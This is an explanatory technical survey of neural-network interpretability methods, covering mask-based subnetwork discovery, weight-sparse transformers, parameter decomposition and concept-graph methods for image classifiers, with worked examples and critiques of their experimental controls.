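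Shilov and colleagues expect some communities to be circuits in which different neurons carry out successive steps, and others to be sets of neurons that push the prediction in the same direction. The "an + vowel" neurons could be either. To find out which, one could remove the neurons in layers 2 and 5 and measure whether the activation of the neuron in layer 14 changes. The same experiment on whole communities would give directed edges between communities, and RelP could first narrow down which pairs to test.

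## Finding subnetworks by masking and by splitting weights

The methods so far score neurons and then sort them into groups. Another approach starts from a task and searches for the smallest part of the network that can perform the task alone. Researchers attach an on-off switch, or mask, to every unit and train the switches while keeping the network's weights fixed. The units that stay on form a subnetwork, which can serve as a node in a graph.

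### Training a mask

The training objective adds a price for every unit kept to the error on the task:

$$\min_m \;\; \mathbb{E}\left[L\big(f(x;\, m \odot \phi),\, y\big)\right] + \lambda\,\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} m_i$$

Here $f$ is the network, $\phi$ its fixed weights, and $L$ the loss on input $x$ with correct answer $y$. Each of the $d$ switches $m_i$ is 0 or 1, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty for keeping units on. With 1,000 switches and $\lambda = 1$, each unit left on adds a penalty of 0.001, so a unit is worth keeping only if switching it off would raise the task loss by more than 0.001.

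The rise in loss depends on which other units are on, so masks treat redundancy differently from the scores described earlier. In the example where $y = \min(1, a + b)$, RelP gives both neurons the same score, but a mask keeps one and drops the other, because the second neuron adds to the penalty without improving the output. A trained mask therefore shows which units are enough for a task but can leave out backups like those in the "an + vowel" group.

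Gradient descent can't adjust a switch that jumps from 0 to 1, because the slope is zero everywhere except at the jump. Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021), in *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, used a softer switch with a trainable parameter $\theta$ and some randomness:

$$S = \sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{U}{1-U} + \theta\right)\right) \qquad Z = \min\big(1, \max(0,\; 1.2\,S - 0.1)\big)$$

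Here $U$ is a random number between 0 and 1, $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, $\beta$ is a constant, and $Z$ is the value of the switch. With $\beta = 1$ and $\theta = 0$, the switch is fully off a twelfth of the time, fully on a twelfth of the time, and in between otherwise. At $\theta = 5$ it is fully on about 93% of the time, and at $\theta = -5$ it is fully off just as often. The penalty is the average probability that a switch is not fully off, which changes smoothly with $\theta$.

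Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, rounded each switch to 0 or 1 when running the network, because intermediate values would rescale the weights and could change the function the network performs. They ignored the rounding when computing the gradient, a method called the straight-through estimator.

### Masks over neurons, weights and edges

Cao, Sanh and Rush tried masking units of several sizes in BERT, an early transformer language model. By their count, masking whole matrices takes 72 switches, masking neurons takes about 55,000, and masking individual weights takes 42 million. Their "neurons" are single columns of weight matrices, so not all of them are MLP neurons in the sense used here.

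Cao, Sanh and Rush wanted to improve on probing, which trains a small classifier on a model's activations to see whether they contain a property such as each word's part of speech. A powerful classifier may learn the task itself, whereas a mask can only remove parts of the model (though they also trained a simple output layer). On dependency parsing, the task of working out the grammatical links between words, neuron masks scored 86.9 and the small classifier 76.7. The subnetworks for parts of speech lay in the earliest layers, followed by those for parsing and then those for recognising names.

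*Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing* (2023) trains a mask to find the part of a layer that computes a hypothesised intermediate quantity, then ablates that part to see how the model's answers change.

Csordás and colleagues masked individual weights in small networks. They argued that neurons are like wires, so two computations can use the same neuron without using any of the same weights. A group of neurons doesn't show whether the computations that share it also share weights.

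Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, masked the connections between attention heads and MLPs. If component $j$ produces $y_j$ on the real prompt and $\tilde y_j$ on a counterfactual prompt, then a later component $i$ receives

$$\sum_{j} \left[ z_{ji}\, y_j + (1 - z_{ji})\, \tilde y_j \right]$$

where $z_{ji}$ is the mask on the edge from $j$ to $i$. The model has to store every component's output separately, which takes more memory than keeping only their sum in the residual stream.

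Edge pruning worked well on larger datasets. On 100,000 examples of a task in which GPT-2 Small must work out who received an object, it took 51 minutes and found a circuit with a KL divergence of 0.20 from the full model. A method that ranks edges by gradient scores took over three hours, and its circuit had a KL divergence of 3.78. Bhaskar and colleagues also tested edge pruning on two small transformers they had compiled from known programs, so they knew the correct circuits, and it recovered both circuits exactly. However, the nodes in edge pruning are whole MLPs and attention heads, so these results do not show how well masks recover neuron groups.

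Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*, trained masks over weights and edges together. *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models* (2026) applies their method to speech models.

### Turning overlap into an edge

Masks for two tasks select two groups of units, and the units they share provide an edge between the groups. Csordás and colleagues measured this overlap in two ways. Intersection over union (IoU) divides the number of shared units by the number of units in at least one mask. Intersection over minimum (IoMin) divides the number of shared units by the size of the smaller mask, so it equals 1 when one mask lies entirely inside the other.

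Suppose a network has 1,000 neurons, and the masks for tasks A, B and C keep 50, 200 and 100 of them.

| Pair | Shared | Expected by chance | IoU | IoMin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 40 | 10 | 0.19 | 0.80 |
| A and C | 5 | 5 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| B and C | 20 | 20 | 0.07 | 0.20 |

Only A and B should be connected by an edge. B and C share four times as many neurons as A and C, but only because B is larger. The IoU for A and B is low, but their IoMin is high because B's mask contains most of A's. The neurons in these two masks could be split into three groups: 40 used for both, 10 used only for A, and 160 used only for B.

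Bhaskar and colleagues give a real example from CodeLlama-13B, a language model for code. The task was to evaluate expressions such as "(not False) and True". They found one circuit for prompts with instructions and another for prompts with three solved examples. The table gives the accuracy of each.

| Edges kept | Number of edges | With instructions | With solved examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3,872,820 | 82.00% | 89.25% |
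| Instruction circuit | 1,041 | 79.25% | 74.50% |
| Solved-example circuit | 1,464 | 75.75% | 87.25% |
| Edges in both circuits | 653 | 72.50% | 68.25% |

The IoMin is 0.63 and the IoU is 0.35, whereas two random circuits of these sizes would share less than one edge on average. The shared edges support much of the performance on both kinds of prompt. The 811 edges found only in the solved-example circuit add another 19 percentage points on prompts with solved examples.

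A lack of overlap is harder to interpret, because two groups with no edge between them may still perform the same operation. Csordás and colleagues trained networks to add two separate pairs of numbers, $a + b$ and $c + d$, and found that the masks for the two sums shared few weights. In a recurrent network, removing the weights for the first sum cut its accuracy from 100% to 2% and left the second at 100%, so the network had evidently learned addition twice. When addition and multiplication used the same inputs and outputs, the masks shared more weights in the first and last layers. Overlap depended more on where the numbers entered and left the network than on the operation it performed on them.

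For this reason, Csordás and colleagues put more emphasis on how removing one task's weights affects another task. In image classifiers, they found weights that were necessary for only one class. After they removed those for "airplane", the network labelled more airplanes as birds and ships, which often share a blue background. Such tests give directed edges, because removing task A's weights may harm task B more than removing B's weights harms A.

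Masks require someone to choose the tasks, whereas neuron communities come from a model's behaviour on general text. Interpreting the overlap between masks for different tasks also requires comparing it with the overlap between masks for the same task. If two masks trained separately on task A share only half their neurons, a similar overlap between masks for A and B could mean that both tasks use the same mechanism.

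### Masks can find subnetworks in untrained networks

When a subnetwork found by masking performs a task, the mask may have created that ability by deleting the right weights. *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets* (2019) reports that a mask can raise the accuracy of a network with random weights from chance to nearly 40%. In *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2019), Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues masked a large image classifier with random weights and found a subnetwork that matched a smaller, fully trained classifier on ImageNet.

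They attribute this to the enormous number of subnetworks in a large network. Even 300 on/off switches allow about $2 \times 10^{90}$ combinations. If only one in $10^{80}$ worked, there would still be 20 billion working subnetworks.

Transformers have the same problem. Shen, Yao and colleagues (2021), in *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?*, built a translation model by applying different masks to a single layer of random weights. With pretrained word vectors, it reached 98% of a small trained transformer's score on one translation benchmark.

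The most direct control is to train the same kind of mask on a randomised copy of the network. Cao, Sanh and Rush did this with their neuron masks.

| Task | Trained BERT | Random layers, trained word vectors | All random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 93.39 | 87.53 | 71.53 |
| Dependency parsing | 86.86 | 54.31 | 39.84 |
| Recognising names | 87.94 | 68.09 | 30.83 |

The parsing result is good evidence that BERT's trained layers contain information about grammar, because the score falls by over 30 points without them. The score of 93 for parts of speech is much weaker evidence, since a mask over random layers scores within six points of it and word vectors alone contain a lot of information about parts of speech. Masks over individual weights have far more switches, so they need a separate control.

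*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends randomised networks as a null model for interpretability in general, and suggests milder versions such as resetting one block of layers or using a partly trained model. It also considers this a minimal test, because a trained network may contain several mechanisms that could each produce the same behaviour.

A second control is to test completeness by removing the subnetwork from the full model. The weights that Csordás and colleagues found for the first sum passed this test, but Yu and colleagues report that circuits found by activation patching often fail it.

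Beating random subnetworks is less informative, because a trained mask would do that even in a network with random weights. The circuits in *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) were more faithful than at least 80% of random circuits, including ones many times larger, but this only rules out luck as the explanation.

### Training models with few weights

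In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) changed how the network is trained rather than how subnetworks are found in it. They trained small transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which makes it difficult for the network to spread a concept over many neurons.

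To find a circuit, they trained a mask over neurons, attention channels, and the places where each layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. They replaced everything outside the circuit with its average activation. Across 20 simple coding tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary (dense) model with the same pretraining loss. Removing a circuit from the full model severely damaged its performance on the task.

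The circuit for closing a quotation has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Two neurons in the first MLP layer respond to the opening quote. One fires for any quote, and the other is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening quote and copies the second to the end of the string, where that second signal determines which quote comes next. The main components of this circuit have 41 connections to the whole network, so even in a sparse model most of their connections serve other purposes.

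Another circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute this average and cause a mistake. The full model made that mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. A correct prediction about new inputs is much stronger evidence for a circuit than a low loss on the examples used to find it.

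*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that a substantial share of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be interpreted on their own, far more than in dense models.

At a fixed model size, making the weights sparser gives smaller circuits but worse predictions. Widening the model improves this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues struggled to keep the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, and the researchers do not expect them to match frontier models.

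They therefore tried training a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with learned maps called bridges that translate activations between the two. Changing the "quote type" signal in the sparse model and translating the change into the dense model made the dense model much more likely to produce the other kind of quote. The effect was weaker in a second example. Researchers could in principle study a dense model's circuits this way, but the evidence so far is preliminary.

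### When a small circuit is the wrong circuit

The search for circuits in sparse models still uses a trained mask, so the old objection applies that the mask may build a circuit the model doesn't use. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, trained similar models on simple stories and mostly reproduced the finding that sparse models have smaller circuits. Drori then trained a mask on a nonsense task, in which the model had to write "is" after a sentence about a man and "when" after one about a woman. A circuit of about 30 nodes did this with over 95% accuracy. The real task, choosing "he" or "she", needed about 10 nodes. The model had no reason to learn the nonsense task, so the mask had assembled the circuit from parts with other uses.

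Some nodes also changed roles. One node distinguished questions from statements in the pruned model but not in the original. In another circuit, an attention head that had focused on a person's name spread its attention evenly over the sentence after pruning.

The clearest failure involved sentences with two names, where the correct pronoun matches the gender of the first. Drori trained masks only on sentences in which the names had different genders, so a circuit could do equally well by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second name. Of 100 training runs, 77 produced circuits that reached the target loss. Many of these circuits gave the correct pronoun almost no probability when both names had the same gender, although the full model gave it 81% on average. Researchers can detect this problem by testing on inputs where the two rules give different answers, but only if they think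 of both rules.

Drori set removed nodes to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues replaced them with averages. Using zero gave smaller circuits but may also have made them less faithful. In a comment on the post, a researcher in parameter decomposition pointed out a more general weakness, which is that removing many nodes at once lets a mask select nodes whose effects cancel. The commenter suggested removing random or deliberately harmful subsets instead.

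### Splitting weights into components

Parameter decomposition applies this stricter test while also learning which units to use. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, work mainly at the interpretability company Goodfire. They write each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces called subcomponents:

$$W \approx \sum_c U_c V_c^{\top}$$

Each subcomponent reads one input direction, $V_c$, and writes one output direction, $U_c$. The aim is to split the weights so that the model needs only a few subcomponents on any one token.

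A second network, trained at the same time, gives each subcomponent an importance $g$ between 0 and 1 on each token. Training then multiplies the subcomponent by a mask that can take any value from $g$ to 1. A subcomponent with importance 1 therefore stays on, while one with importance 0 may be on, off or partly on, and the model's output should stay the same in every case.

Suppose two subcomponents change a token's score by +3 and −3. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, so an ordinary mask would discard them. Removing either one alone changes the score by 3, so Bushnaq and colleagues' method has to treat both as important.

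The objective has five terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \beta_1 \mathcal{L}_{\text{adversarial}} + \beta_2 \mathcal{L}_{\text{random}} + \beta_3 \mathcal{L}_{\text{importance}} + \beta_4 \mathcal{L}_{\text{frequency}} + \beta_5 \mathcal{L}_{\text{leftover}}$$

- **Adversarial and random.** Both measure the KL divergence from the original model's predictions. One uses random masks, and the other uses gradients to search for the most damaging masks allowed.
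- **Importance.** This penalises the total importance on each token, so that few subcomponents count as necessary.
- **Frequency.** This discourages subcomponents that do several unrelated jobs. If one subcomponent is fully important on 200 tokens, its cost is $200 \log_2 201 \approx 1{,}530$ before averaging. Splitting it into two that each cover 100 tokens costs $2 \times 100 \log_2 101 \approx 1{,}332$.
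- **Leftover.** This keeps the sum of the subcomponents close to the original weights.

Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They used 9,972 subcomponents across 24 weight matrices, and each token needed 205 of them on average. The table shows how well the model predicted text under different masks, with the leftover weights removed. The last column gives the share of the original training computation that would produce an equally good model.

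| Subcomponents on | Loss | Equivalent training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |

The loss rises by less than a tenth, but the last column shows a considerable drop in ability. The decomposition also fails under strong attack. After 20 steps of searching for harmful masks, the KL divergence was 0.83, above the 0.7 that Shilov and colleagues treat as damage to a prediction. After 160 steps it was 25. These figures mean that many supposedly unimportant subcomponents still matter in some combinations, although Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness would not be desirable.

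The comparison with transcoders replaced all four MLP layers at once. At equal sparsity, measured by either active units or active parameters, the decomposition raised the loss less than the transcoders did. However, the transcoders were trained to reproduce each layer's output, and the decomposition to reproduce the model's final predictions. The advantage disappeared when both methods had the same training objective, although the decomposition did better when the test used a different objective from training.

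The subcomponents were about as interpretable as ordinary transcoder features when Bushnaq and colleagues ignored importances below 0.1. They tested this by showing a language model several texts that activated a unit and one that did not, and asking it to pick the odd one out. Subcomponents were less prone to feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary breaks one general feature into many narrow ones. Giving the decomposition up to four times as many subcomponents barely changed how many it used, whereas larger transcoders used more features.

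### How subcomponents relate to neurons and to each other

A neuron is a special case of a subcomponent. In an MLP's first matrix, this is a subcomponent whose output direction $U_c$ is nonzero for only one neuron. Most output directions are spread over several neurons. If $U_c = (2, 1, 0)$ and the input along $V_c$ is 3, the subcomponent adds 6, 3 and 0 to the inputs of three neurons. It acts like a neuron group with weighted membership, and one neuron can belong to many such groups. Subcomponents of the second matrix read from neurons in the same way.

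Subcomponents can also span several attention heads. In the model's second layer, one subcomponent responds to forms of "to be" and helps determine which tokens the model attends to. It interacts with another that responds to "it", and together they detect phrases such as "it is" across several heads. Within a single head, the strength of their interaction depends on the dot product of their output directions, so some edges can be computed directly from the weights. For other connections, Bushnaq and colleagues use gradient scores to draw a separate graph for each behaviour.

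Each subcomponent belongs to a single weight matrix, so a mechanism that spans several layers consists of a group of subcomponents. Bushnaq and colleagues developed a clustering method to find these groups but rarely used it, because subcomponents were usually interpretable on their own. They also edited subcomponents by hand to change how the model predicts emoticons, which tests their account of the weights more directly than checking whether the texts that activate a subcomponent are similar. They mainly compare subcomponents with transcoders, so it remains unclear whether a graph of subcomponents explains more than a graph of ordinary neurons of the same size.

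## Building concept graphs in image classifiers

A concept graph is built from patterns in the activations rather than from parts of the network such as neuron groups, masked subnetworks or weight components, so a node may involve every neuron in a layer. *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)* (Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis, 2024) builds one such graph for each class in an image classifier. Each node is a cluster of activations, and each edge is an estimate of how much a concept in one layer contributes to a concept in a later one. The method needs 50 images of the class and no list of concepts in advance.

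### From image regions to concepts

The connectome method begins at the last layer chosen for the graph. Each position in that layer's feature map has an activation vector, and a clustering algorithm groups positions with similar vectors into regions of the image. The method uses the silhouette score to choose the number of regions. It then splits each region using the activations one layer down, and repeats this until it reaches the earliest layer. A region that covers a whole truck may split into wheels and windows, and then into patches of colour.

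An earlier method, ACE, divides the image by colour and uses the same regions for every layer. In ResNet50, ACE's regions covered about 2% of the image at all four layers Kowal and colleagues examined. The connectome's regions grew from 4% in the first of these layers to 48% in the last. This matches the growth in the area of the image that each position responds to.

The method then blanks out everything outside each region, enlarges the region to the size of a full image and runs it through the network again. This prevents the surroundings from affecting the region's activations, although the blank area may affect them. Averaging the activations over all positions gives one vector per region. K-means sorts these vectors into 25 clusters per layer, and the method discards small clusters. The centre of each remaining cluster is a concept.

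In one graph for tow trucks, a "wheel" concept and an "asphalt" concept feed into a "wheel on the road" concept. Across classes, the number of concepts peaks at around 20, about a third of the way through the network, and falls to around two by the end, usually the object and its background.

The settings partly determine these counts. K-means starts with 25 clusters, so 20 is near the maximum. The minimum cluster size is

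$$Y = -102 + \frac{217}{1 + e^{-0.0004\,t}}$$

where $t$ is presumably the number of regions in the layer. If each of the 50 images has two regions in the last layer, then $t = 100$ and $Y \approx 8.7$. The 25 clusters would contain only four regions each on average, so most would be too small to keep. The final pair of concepts may therefore reflect the pruning rule as well as the network.

### What an edge between concepts measures

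To draw an edge, the method first finds a direction for the earlier concept by training a linear classifier on the earlier layer's activations to distinguish the concept's regions from random images. This direction, $V$, is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points towards the concept. It is called a concept activation vector.

The method then takes each region $x$ that belongs to the later concept and checks whether a small step along $V$ brings it closer to that concept's centre. If $z_x$ is the region's activation in the earlier layer, $f$ is the computation between the two layers, and $q$ is the later concept's centre, the sensitivity is

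$$S(x) = -\nabla_{z}\,\lVert f(z_x) - q \rVert_2 \cdot V$$

The edge weight is the share of the later concept's regions with a positive sensitivity:

$$e = \frac{\text{number of regions with } S(x) > 0}{\text{number of regions}}$$

The paper's formula lacks the minus sign, but its explanation requires it, because a positive score is meant to indicate a shrinking distance. The pseudocode also counts scores above 1, whereas the formula counts scores above 0.

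For example, suppose the later layer has a single value, $y$, and moving one unit along the "wheel" direction raises $y$ by 2. The later concept has four regions, with $y$ equal to 6, 7, 7 and 12, so their centre is 8. A small step along the wheel direction moves the first three regions closer to the centre and the last one further away, so the edge weight is 0.75.

If the four values are instead 4, 7, 9 and 12, the centre is still 8, and the wheel direction still raises $y$ by 2 per unit. But two regions move closer and two move away, so the weight falls to 0.5, which Kowal and colleagues treat as no relation.

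The same problem arises with more dimensions, because the centre is the average of the regions' own vectors. If the layers in between were linear, with a combined effect $J$, then

$$\sum_x \lVert f(z_x) - q \rVert\, S(x) = -\Big(\sum_x \big(f(z_x) - q\big)\Big) \cdot JV = 0$$

The movements towards and away from the centre would cancel once each was weighted by the region's distance. The edge weight could differ from 0.5 only if the regions were spread unevenly around the centre. Real networks are nonlinear, so an earlier concept can affect regions differently. Even so, a weight near 0.5 does not show that the earlier concept is unimportant.

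In ResNet50, the average weights for the first three of the four layers were 0.41, 0.55 and 0.48. The average was 0.92 for edges from the last layer to the class, which measure the effect on the class output directly and don't use a cluster centre. The difference fits the problem described above, though an average near 0.5 could also come from a mixture of high and low weights.

The weight also doesn't measure the size of the effect. In the example, raising $y$ by 0.02 per unit would produce the same edges as raising it by 2. To remove accidental edges, Kowal and colleagues repeat the calculation with 20 sets of random images and keep only weights that differ significantly from 0.5.

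### Testing the concepts and the edges

To test the concepts, Kowal and colleagues suppressed them in 50 randomly chosen ImageNet classes. They picked one concept at random in each of four layers and subtracted a multiple of its direction from the activations:

$$z \leftarrow z - \epsilon\,\frac{q}{\lVert q \rVert_2}$$

As $\epsilon$ increased, accuracy fell faster than it did with random directions in every model they tested.

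Random directions are a weak control. ResNet50's last layer has 2,048 channels, and two random directions in that many dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.02, so a random direction has little in common with the activations the network produces. A concept's centre is an average of real activations, so subtracting it would probably do damage even if the cluster had no clear meaning. The centre of a concept from an unrelated class would be a better control.

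The test of the edges compared two numbers for each concept. The first was the average path strength, calculated by averaging the edge weights along each path from the concept to the class and then averaging over all the paths. The second was the sum of the class's logits (its raw output scores) over all the concept's regions. The two numbers were positively correlated in both convolutional networks and transformers.

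The logit sum depends on the number of regions as well as how strongly each one suggests the class. Averaging along a path can also hide a weak edge, since a path with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 scores the same as one with two weights of 0.5. More importantly, the test relates each concept to the final class and provides little evidence about any particular edge between concepts. A direct test would suppress an earlier concept and measure whether the later one becomes weaker.

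On one graphics card, a graph of four layers took 15 minutes on average and a graph of every layer took 36 hours. A four-layer graph for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes would therefore take more than ten days.

### The tricycle that looked like a rickshaw

Kowal and colleagues used their graphs to investigate why ResNet50 classified a picture of a tricycle as a rickshaw. They built graphs for both classes, divided the picture into regions and matched each region to the nearest concept in either graph. The wheels and handlebars were closest to tricycle concepts. From the second layer onwards, the collapsible hood and the background were closest to rickshaw concepts.

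This suggests that the hood and background caused the mistake, but Kowal and colleagues did not suppress either concept to see whether the prediction changed. The regions may simply have looked more like parts of a rickshaw. The NeurFlow experiment on bees provides stronger evidence because masking the petal and green-background neurons changed the predictions.

### Finding neurons from example images

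Another way to find a concept is to give the network a few pictures of it and trace which neurons process them. Rajaram, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Discovery of Visual Circuits*, developed a method for this called cross-layer attribution. For a neuron $m$ and a neuron $n$ in the next layer, the score is

$$A(m, n) = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X} |a_m(x)|\,\frac{\partial \lVert a_n(x) \rVert_2}{\partial a_m}$$

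where $X$ is the set of example images and $a$ is a neuron's activation. The method selects a fixed number of neurons, $k$, in each layer. It then sweeps back and forth through the layers, replacing neurons with others that have stronger connections to those selected in the neighbouring layer, until the set stops changing.

With 100 car images and $k = 5$, the method recovered all four neurons in a car circuit that Olah and colleagues had found by hand in InceptionV1. It also found other neurons that respond to cars.

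Rajaram and colleagues then constructed a dataset whose concepts they knew in advance. Each image contained objects from two ImageNet classes, such as a tabby cat and pajamas, on a plain background. They retrained InceptionV1 to recognise 20 such pairs, all drawn from ten objects. Removing the tabby circuit should impair recognition only of the pairs that include a tabby.

Disabling a concept's circuit lowered accuracy on the classes containing the concept and slightly raised it on the others. Disabling random neurons, or neurons chosen by the size of their weights, had a negligible effect. Disabling the most active neurons had a significant effect, but a much smaller one than disabling the circuit.

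After the researchers disabled the sports car circuit, the network was about equally likely to assign a picture of a sports car and a loafer to any of the loafer classes, apparently because it still recognized the loafer but not the sports car. This is good evidence that the circuit represented the intended concept. However, training on labelled pairs probably encouraged the network to represent the two objects separately, and ordinary classifiers may not separate concepts so neatly.

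Rajaram and colleagues also tested the method on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Writing "red traffic light" on a picture of a green light can mislead CLIP. Removing a circuit for text raised its accuracy on such pictures from 3% to 87%. The main weakness they acknowledge is that the user must choose the number of neurons in each layer.

### Requiring both influence and similarity

Cross-layer attribution combines everything that the example images share into one circuit. Kwon and colleagues wanted a separate circuit for each concept in an image. Their Granular Concept Circuits keep neurons as nodes and use two scores to decide which neurons to connect.

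The neuron sensitivity score measures influence. Kwon and colleagues set a source neuron $s$ to zero and measure how much the activation of each neuron $t$ in the next layer falls:

$$S_{\text{NS}}(s,t) = \frac{\max\big(0,\; a_t - a_t^{(s=0)}\big)}{\sum_{t'} \max\big(0,\; a_{t'} - a_{t'}^{(s=0)}\big)}$$

The semantic flow score measures similarity. If $T_s$ and $T_t$ are the sets of images that activate the two neurons most strongly, then

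$$S_{\text{SF}}(s,t) = \frac{|T_s \cap T_t|}{|T_s|}$$

Suppose that setting a "blue" neuron to zero lowers three later neurons by 6, 3 and 1. Their sensitivity scores are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Of their 50 top images each, the later neurons share 2, 20 and 25 with the blue neuron, so their flow scores are 0.04, 0.4 and 0.5. With thresholds of 0.2 for sensitivity and 0.1 for flow, the blue neuron connects only to the second neuron. The first is excluded because its top images are mostly different, and the third because it depends too little on the blue neuron.

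The algorithm builds each circuit forwards from one neuron:

1. Take the neurons whose activation on the image is in the top 1% of their activations across the dataset. Each is the starting point of a circuit.
2. Mask the starting neuron and calculate both scores for every neuron in the next layer.
3. Connect the neurons that pass both thresholds, using the sensitivity score as the edge weight.
4. Repeat from each newly connected neuron until no further neurons pass.

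The sensitivity threshold comes from a statistical model of unusually large scores, and Kwon and colleagues recommend setting its starting point between the 90th and 95th percentiles. The flow threshold is the average flow score in the target layer, so a later neuron passes only if it shares more top images with the source than the average neuron in its layer does.

These rules favour certain kinds of connection. The sensitivity score sets negative effects to zero, so the circuits can't show inhibition, such as the inhibition between the left-facing and right-facing dog pathways in InceptionV1. The flow score makes it hard to show how a network combines simple parts into something new. A curve detector may be essential to a dog detector, but the images with the strongest curves are mostly not of dogs. Granular circuits are therefore better suited to following one theme as it becomes more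 specific, as in a peacock circuit that begins with blue tones and leads to blue scales and other decorative blue patterns.

ResNets create another difficulty because each block adds its input to its output, channel by channel. Masking a channel therefore tends to lower the same channel's activation in the next block, even if that block does no relevant computation. In one published ResNet50 example, channel 861 appears in four successive blocks. Some of the edges between these appearances may simply reflect a signal that the network passes along unchanged.

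### What happened when the circuits were removed

Kwon and colleagues removed the neurons in the circuits for 100 ImageNet images and measured the fall in the output logit. They repeated the test with the same number of neurons chosen at random, and again with as many from outside the circuits. The table gives the falls, calculated from the logits reported for each model.

| Neurons removed | ResNet50 | ResNet101 | VGG19 | MobileNetV3 | Average |
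|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the circuits | 10.76 | 11.28 | 8.01 | 4.39 | 8.61 |
| Random | 1.51 | 3.66 | 1.91 | 2.33 | 2.35 |
| Outside the circuits | 1.05 | 2.88 | 1.01 | 1.46 | 1.60 |

The paper reports averages of 8.60, 2.35 and 1.74. The first two match the figures for the individual models apart from rounding, but the third should be 1.60, a correction that slightly favours the method. The results also vary widely between models, which the averages don't show. Removing the circuits did about seven times as much damage as removing random neurons in ResNet50, but less than twice as much in MobileNetV3.

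Kwon and colleagues measured accuracy in transformers, because normalisation can hide changes in the logits. Removing the circuits lowered accuracy by an average of 34 percentage points across three models, including 45 points in Swin-T and 18 in ViT. Removing random neurons lowered it by an average of 0.8 points.

They take these results as evidence that the circuits are faithful and complete. However, every test removes neurons from an otherwise intact network, and none keeps only the circuit. The results therefore show that the network needs these neurons, but not that they alone are enough to produce its output.

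Random neurons are also a weak baseline. Every circuit begins with a neuron that is unusually active on the image, and Rajaram and colleagues found that disabling highly active neurons, chosen without analyzing their connections, can do considerable damage. A comparison with the same number of highly active neurons would show what the two scores add. In ResNet50, loosening the threshold from the 95th to the 90th percentile allowed more neurons into the circuits but made little difference. The logit fell by 10.2 instead of 10.8.

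To test the edges, Kwon and colleagues removed them from the last block of ResNet50 in order of sensitivity score, then added them back. Removing the top edges lowered performance, and adding them raised it. Performance changed slightly more steeply with the gradient-based method of Rajaram and colleagues, so its highest-ranked edges had a somewhat larger effect. The method of Kwon and colleagues produced the larger fall overall, which they attribute to extracting many circuits instead of one. Extracting more circuits improves coverage, but the larger fall doesn't show that each edge is more accurate. For someone who needs only a ranking of connections, gradients seem at least as good as masking.

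The circuits also helped explain why ResNet50 had classified a schipperke, a small black dog, as a soccer ball. Zeroing the neurons in a circuit for soccer balls raised the schipperke logit, as did doubling the activations in a circuit for black objects. This experiment is better evidence about the cause of a mistake than the tricycle case, because it changed the network and measured the result.

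### Directions and neuron groups as nodes

Kowal and colleagues criticise filter-based methods for ignoring superposition, which is the reason for using directions instead. A direction can represent a pattern across the whole layer without including everything else the layer's neurons do.

However, a direction is hard to locate in the network. Kwon and colleagues object that the connectome doesn't line up with the network's structure, so it can't identify exactly where a concept arises. For example, a direction of length 1 spread evenly over 2,048 channels has a weight of only 0.022 on each. Keeping half of the channels would preserve only 71% of its length, so there would be no short list of neurons to inspect or mask.

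A neuron group gives the user a list of neurons, who can then mask them, inspect their weights and look for them in other graphs. But masking them also removes any other concepts that polysemantic neurons in the group encode.

Concept directions don't fully avoid this problem. Suppose a layer has two neurons, and the directions for "wheel" and "window" are (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8). Their cosine similarity is 0.96, so removing the wheel direction from the activations would leave only 28% of the length of the window direction. Cluster centres are especially likely to overlap like this in networks with ReLU, where activations are never negative. K-means separates the regions into different clusters but does not make the directions independent.

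A connectome describes what 50 images of a class have in common, so it can miss a detail that matters in only one of them. Granular circuits start from a single image and can include details unrelated to its class. In one example, images of tanks, minibuses and moving vans shared a "wheel" circuit. A drawback is that each image produces many separate circuits, and Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that strict thresholds can split a single concept across several of them.

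### The study of 33 people

The only direct evidence comparing granular circuits with the connectome is a user study by Kwon and colleagues. Of the 33 participants, 70% agreed that the granular circuits captured more meaningful and diverse concepts than the connectome, and more than 90% found the connections in the granular circuits appropriate. Participants rated the circuits' relevance to the image at 3.65 out of 5 and their diversity at 4.0.

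If each person gave one answer, 70% is about 23 people, and the 95% margin of error is roughly 16 percentage points. A majority preference is therefore likely, but its size is uncertain. Granular circuits also have an advantage in the diversity comparison because they divide one image into many small graphs.

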